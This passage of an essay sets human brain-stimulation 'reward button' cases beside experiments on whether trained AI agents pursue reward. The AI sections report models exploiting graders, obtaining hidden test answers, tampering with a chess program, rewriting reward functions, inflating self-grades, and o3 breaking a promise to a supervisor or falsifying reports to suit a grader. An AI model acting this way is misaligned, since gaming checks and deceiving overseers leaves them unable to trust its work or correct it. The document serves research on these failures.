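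Some results support Redish's model, which predicts that experienced animals should release dopamine both at the signal for cocaine and when the cocaine arrives. Researchers have seen this in rats, but the review *Disordered gambling* reports that tests in people are less clear. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues found that in rats that had given themselves cocaine, dopamine neurons did not fire less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Normally they do, and that drop in firing lets *Q* come back down. A habit might therefore persist because its value cannot fall, even if it has stopped rising.

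All of these experiments used drugs, and an electrode may fit the model better because it can drive the dopamine system directly. The cleanest tests have used light to activate dopamine neurons. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice pressed a lever for this light and, unlike with food, did not slow down through satiation. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, some mice kept stimulating themselves even when it also brought a shock to the feet. Stimulating dopamine neurons can also undo blocking, so that animals learn about a cue they would otherwise ignore. This is what we would expect if the stimulation acts as a prediction error. It doesn't show that the error persists once the animal fully expects the stimulation, which Redish's model needs it to do.

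Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, report that mice that had learned to press steadily for the light also soon pressed much less when it stopped. This quick drop doesn't rule out a runaway value, because even a *Q* of 39 falls below 5 after 20 unrewarded presses at the same learning rate, compared with seven for a *Q* of 10.

### What the human cases support

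A popular version of Turner's argument relies entirely on exposure. In *You misunderstand wireheading*, the blogger thesolarprincess writes that she feels no compulsion to put an electrode in her brain because her brain has never trained on one, but that if she tried it she would want to spend her life attached to it. The patients are good evidence for her first claim and against her second. Even at ten presses a day, B-7 would have pressed about 1,200 times in seventeen weeks, and the learner in the example passes the break-even point after seven presses. With a learning rate a hundred times smaller, *Q* would still have reached about 7, above the break-even value of 5. Lack of exposure can explain why people without electrodes don't crave them, but not why people who had pressed many times showed restraint.

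Turner's other reason, that people foresee what the button would do to them and refuse, also explains little here. The patients accepted electrodes as treatment and pressed the buttons, so their values could have restrained them only after they had felt the current. None of the cases clearly shows that this happened.

Turner claims that reward can strengthen behaviour that aims at something other than reward. The best human evidence for this is patient B-10, if he really did press his thalamic button to recover a memory, since a single clear case is enough to show that this can happen in people.

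The planners' side has better evidence that people can come to want the stimulation itself. The thalamic patient got around her stimulator's limit, a small human example of an agent intervening in its own reward. The man in Tübingen and Denys's patient both asked for a setting because of how it felt. None of the three had grown up with stimulation, so this kind of want can form quickly in an adult. But wanting the stimulation is very different from wanting nothing else. The thalamic patient begged for limits, and the man in Tübingen asked to be only a little happier.

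Of the accounts here, Byrnes's fits the patients best, mainly because it allows a reward to become one goal among others. Holton and Berridge (2014) make a related point about addiction in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*. They accept that people cannot directly control their dopamine system, but argue that they may still be able to control how it influences what they do, much as people cannot choose what they see but can choose how to act on it. If so, a patient could have a strong learned urge to press the button and still resist it, though he might fail if he was tired, depressed or in pain.

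### Where the analogy with learning algorithms fails

In a learning algorithm, programmers know exactly what they change when they raise the reward. When a doctor passes a current through the septal region, nobody knows which term of the equation it changes, or whether it changes one at all. The possibilities have different consequences:

| If the current acts on | The pull of the button | Resemblance to the record |
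|---|---|---|
| The reward, *r* | Rises towards a limit and stays there | B-7's long use with relief, although his counter could not show whether it levelled off |
| The prediction error, in a way that expectation cannot cancel | Keeps growing with the number of presses | The thalamic patient, whose use grew to fill the day |
| The current pull of an action, with no lasting change to *Q* | Is strong during stimulation and soon fades | Priming in rats |

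An electrode could do all of these at once, along with relieving pain, waking the patient up and making his skin tingle. The current also did not switch off the brain's many other sources of reward. A learner with one reward number has no equivalent of enjoying the current while feeling hungry and embarrassed in front of a doctor.

Even brain stimulation that an animal will work for may not teach it everything that a natural reward does. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that mice poked their noses into a hole to get light pulses to their dopamine neurons. But when the mice had to infer which choice was currently the good one, the same pulses did not affect their choices the way a natural reward did. If the same is true of people, a burst of current could make a patient press the button again without giving him any reason to think that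 his life had improved.

The patients were also adults who already had goals. A thirty-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours, and B-7 had the button for about 1,900 waking hours over seventeen weeks, roughly 1% as many. He already had plans, relationships and a habit of thinking about what he was doing. A learning algorithm may receive reward from the first step, so that the reward shapes all of its goals. The patients are therefore better evidence about a mature agent that gains access to its reward late than about one that learns from the start with a visible reward button. Their situation largely matched Turner's advice to keep the button away until the learner can foresee its effects, except that their doctors then gave them the button.

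Most patients also had little time with the button. B-19 had his for a few hours at a time, and researchers chose the sites and limited the current. Long exposure may change how a person decides as well as how much he wants something. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes an experiment in which people learned to respond to stimuli for rewards, and the researchers then made some of the rewards worthless. People with cocaine addiction kept responding for the worthless rewards more often than other people, but responded about as often for those that still had value. They acted more like the model-free learner, which keeps pressing after the reward is gone. The design cannot show whether the drug caused this or whether people with strong habits are more likely to become addicted.

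If long use does shift people towards habit, a few hours in a laboratory would not show it. Patients who had stimulators at home for years are the better test, and the thalamic patient was one of them. Her doctors did not report whether she would have kept turning the dial after it stopped giving her anything she wanted.

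## Experiments on AI systems: do trained agents pursue reward?

Unlike Heath, researchers who train a language model choose its reward, and they can train a second copy with a different reward and compare the two. Turner doubted that training generally makes reward a learner's goal, while Cohen and colleagues argued that a capable planner might adopt reward as its goal. Experiments on trained models can now test parts of this dispute.

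The results are easy to misread because people often conflate three findings. An agent may reward hack, meaning it exploits a flaw in the grader, the program that scores its work. It may reason about the grader. Or it may give up its other aims to raise its score. Only an agent that does the last of these resembles the patient people feared, who presses the button and neglects everything else.

### Exploiting a flaw in the scoring

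An agent can exploit a flaw in its reward without having any concept of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and learned to circle endlessly, crashing into targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Another agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Reward clearly taught this agent a habit, since an agent pursuing reward would have gone for the coin.

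Language models exploit scoring in more elaborate ways. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some runs it found out about hidden tests, and in one task it obtained source code that revealed the expected answer.

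The cheating made the model's abilities very hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours when those runs were excluded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last figure. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

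The test reveals little about what the model was trying to achieve. METR focused on capabilities, not alignment, and believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A model may cheat simply because it is trying to pass the tests, as someone asked it to. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a similar case, in which OpenAI's o3 tampered with a chess program in 88% of runs when it faced a stronger opponent. Wanting to win or wanting reward would each have given an agent a reason to do this.

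Models also cheat much more on some tasks than on others. *Every Model Cheats* describes earlier METR tests in which models cheated in 0.7% of runs on general tasks but in over 30% on research engineering. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times each on twenty tasks and found that more of them tended to cheat on harder tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), cheating was far more common on ambiguous problems.

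These models may cheat when they get stuck and have no standing interest in reward, but a reward maximizer could also cheat on hard tasks and do easy ones honestly. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and a cheat earns full marks with probability *q*. A reward maximizer cheats when *q* is greater than *p*. If *q* is 0.5, it does an easy task honestly when *p* is 0.9 and cheats on a hard one when *p* is 0.1.

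*Breaking Bad* (2026) goes further by changing the agent while keeping the task the same. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside the open model Qwen that indicates a task is going badly, and they built their measure of it without any examples of cheating. Weakening that activity slightly reduced the cheating rate from 97% to 39%. With moderate weakening, the agent still judged the tests impossible but kept trying honest fixes for longer.

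A reward maximizer should not have behaved like this. If it thought the tests were impossible, its *p* was close to zero, and the intervention had not made cheating less likely to work. The result fits a learned reaction to repeated failure better, but the evidence is only moderate, because stronger doses stopped the cheating by hiding the agent's failures from it. The pattern also held less consistently in other models. The activity built up before cheating in Google's Gemma, as it did in Qwen, but in OpenAI's GPT-OSS it distinguished failing runs but not the ones among them that cheated.

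Reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. *EvilGenie* reports that cheating became less common over successive Anthropic reasoning models, though it may only have moved to harder tasks. *Every Model Cheats* summarizes another benchmark, which found no exploits by the newest Claude models and an exploit rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Making the test environment more secure cut exploits by 87.7%, so much of the cheating depends on opportunity.

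### Rewriting the reward, and the spread of cheating

An agent with enough access could alter the rule that computes its reward, much as Portenoy's patient tampered with her stimulator. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that became easier to game, then tested them in new environments where the models could rewrite the reward function. According to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some models did so without being trained to, but in fewer than 1% of cases. Neither retraining them not to game the score nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

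A reward maximizer that saw the opportunity would have taken it almost every time. A rate this low looks more like a habit that occasionally carries over to a new situation, although some models may not have noticed what they could do. The result came from a training series designed to encourage gaming, which limits what we can learn from it about ordinary training. Further training on the altered reward could have made even a rare edit common, just as pressing becomes common in a learner that happens to try the button early.

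Anthropic researchers studied a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that when training rewards a model for exploits its developers didn't intend, the model may start to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Researchers can partly prevent the misbehavior by telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed.

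That remedy matters for Turner's argument because the model learns something different when it has permission to use an exploit, even though the exploit and the reward are the same. We would expect this if reward strengthens whatever led to the action, which may be a disposition to cheat in one case and to follow instructions in the other. It is harder to explain if the model mainly learns to want reward.

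In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's research blog that they had run some of the Anthropic study's tests on o3 partway through its training and found no misalignment. This doesn't contradict the Anthropic study, because o3 had successfully exploited its training tasks only very rarely, so there was little cheating that could lead to wider misalignment.

### Reasoning about the grader

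Schoen and Nitishinskaya mainly studied what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will score or supervise it instead of about the task itself. They followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The share of responses to alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general also rose, even in environments where the model's reasoning didn't get longer. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high. In one test, where the model could falsify its survey answers to a safety review board, the rate fluctuated with no significant net change, although the model increasingly reasoned about oversight and reward.

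At least in some situations, a model can think about its grader much more without behaving worse. People also think about their boss's opinion without caring only about that. But these thoughts have some importance in Turner's account, because training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the learner has them, and o3 had many by the end of this stretch of training.

Models' statements about themselves are a poor substitute for observing their behavior. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared how each of five models said it would handle 200 dilemmas with what it did in 120 coding episodes under different amounts of pressure. The models' stated willingness to take shortcuts was only weakly related to how often they cheated (correlation 0.30, not statistically significant), though with only fifteen combinations of model and pressure to compare, the study could have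 missed a moderate relationship. Models cheated in 264 episodes and clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of them.

A more direct test is to offer a model reward for disobeying instructions. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers asked for one kind of number, such as an even one, and included a hint that the grader would reward the opposite. A copy of o3 saved late in capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early copy or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the researchers told it that this would be misaligned.

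The model gives up almost nothing by answering with an odd number instead of an even one, so obeying the hint is weak evidence that it was highly motivated. Its effort to decipher the hint is more informative. When the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late checkpoint worked out the meaning by reasoning alone and followed it. Olds measured something similar when he tested how much shock a rat would endure on an electrified grid to reach the lever.

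One reader argued that only a model that cares about reward on the current task would follow such an obvious hint, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid giving itself away. One of the researchers disagreed and wrote that "we can't tell what it is". In its long, convoluted reasoning, the model sometimes concluded that the hint was intended or that a threat of human review was a bluff. At that point in training, nobody had penalized it for looking misaligned, so it had little reason to hide.

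### Changing what a model believes the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model would change its behaviour if its beliefs about the grader's preferences changed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies then write code in the style they think the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

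The design needs the conflict because, in a simpler version with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted it. A model whose goal is to help users could likewise infer their preferences from the grader's. The researchers also tested the full method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in nearly every test.

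They applied it to four o3 checkpoints from the run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. As training progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The model's preferences changed much less when the grader wasn't one of the two parties. The trend was strong on some coding tests and mixed on others.

In the most striking test, the model could get the permissions it needed only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and it could then finish the task only by using that tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, while others had learned the reverse.

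| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing made the odds of a broken promise about 68 times as high for the late checkpoint (0.87/0.13 against 0.09/0.91) and about twice as high for the early one. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

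This is the best evidence here that reward can become something like a goal. The late checkpoint usually left the task unfinished when it believed the grader valued honesty, so a fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the result. A fixed commitment to honesty can't explain it either, because the checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it believed would score well, as a reward maximizer's would.

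It doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might please the grader to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself, and their method can't distinguish the two. The same problem would arise with a patient who pressed a button to stay in his doctor's favour. The model may also have had little commitment to honesty in the first place, since it had not yet had safety training. All of the o3 results come from a single training run.

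Training a model to cheat makes this tendency stronger. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to tamper with the tests. On a simple choice of coding style, the shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents never mentioned the models' tricks, so the models had probably learned to pay attention to the grader in general. But the effect was small in the second model, so learning to cheat doesn't always produce a strong interest in the grader's preferences.

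Stating the grader's preference in the prompt worked much less well. Models often ignored it unless the researchers told them to consider it, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its score. When the models did consider it, they sometimes guessed that they were being tested and tried to work out the right answer. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, sided with the grader in one version of the prompt, but slightly against it after the researchers added one line. These responses are much like demand effects in patients, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead.

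### Letting a model set its own reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) report the closest experiment to giving a patient a button. They had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade became the reward. In a comparison condition, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality. Training lasted 500 rounds.

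Africa and Ting first prove that inflating the grade is the best policy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, an honest attempt earns at most *r*, which is less than 1, and a model can always give itself 1. Future rewards count for less by a factor *γ* each round. Inflating every time is worth

1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*)

and being honest once before going back to inflating is worth at most

*r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*)

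The difference is 1 − *r*, which is always positive. This shows what an ideal reward maximizer would do, but a learner still has to discover it. The models could do so easily because they already overrated their work. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the measured quality by 0.55 even when the grade had no effect on the reward, and by 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

Llama's reward on the summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. It had mostly stopped doing the task, but not necessarily because it decided to. Suppose a model's recent grades average 0.7 and it now gives itself 1. The reward is 0.3 above the average, so the update makes everything the model has just written more likely, including a bad summary. Once all its grades are 1, no grade differs from the average, so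 training no longer corrects bad summaries.

The experiment therefore shows that the update rule can build a habit of inflating grades, which neither side disputes. It doesn't show whether the model came to want high grades. The researchers could have tested this by making a high grade require a new action and checking whether the model took it. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, so a model can inflate its grades without losing a skill that is no longer rewarded.

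### How the models compare with the patients

An observer can check whether a learner could reach its own signal, how much learning followed, and what happened to its other aims.

| Learner | Access to its own signal | Learning after access | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, grading itself | Set its own reward | 500 rounds | Mostly stopped doing the task on summaries |
| Mistral, grading itself | Set its own reward | 500 rounds | Kept 75% accuracy in arithmetic |
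| Models in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | Could rewrite the reward function, and rarely did | None in the new environments | Not the subject of the test |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Could only guess what the grader wanted | None during the tests | Broke a promise, or left a task unfinished, to suit the grader |
| B-7 | Could press up to the unit's limit | Seventeen weeks | Used the button to relieve his narcolepsy |
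| The thalamic patient | Got around the limit | Long use at home | Neglected her family, but begged for limits |

Llama may have given up its task, while most patients didn't give up theirs, because the grade was Llama's only reward during training. B-19 still had food, company and his own plans. The number of rewarded actions doesn't explain the difference, since B-19 pressed his button 1,200 times in one session, more than twice as many times as Llama graded itself. Byrnes predicts that a reward button will dominate when nothing competes with it. A better match for the patients would be a model that earned outside rewards for several tasks and set its own reward for one of them. Researchers could then see whether it neglected the rest.

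Another difference between the models and the patients is that B-7 received a burst of current whenever he pressed the button, while GPT-5.6 Sol received no reward for cheating in METR's test and the o3 checkpoints received none for pleasing an imaginary grader. The models may have been continuing a habit from training, like an animal that keeps pressing after the current is turned off. Or they may have mistaken the tests for training, since the late o3 checkpoint's reasoning sometimes included speculation that it was still being trained.

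The order of events also matters, because the patients had adult values before they had a button, while o3 had a long stretch of training on scores before its developers gave it safety training. The released version followed the scoring hint less often than the late checkpoint, so the later training changed its behaviour. One of the researchers who ran that test thinks the tendency was "definitely not completely undone", partly because the released o3 still cheated on some tasks. The researcher doesn't know how much of the tendency the training only hid.
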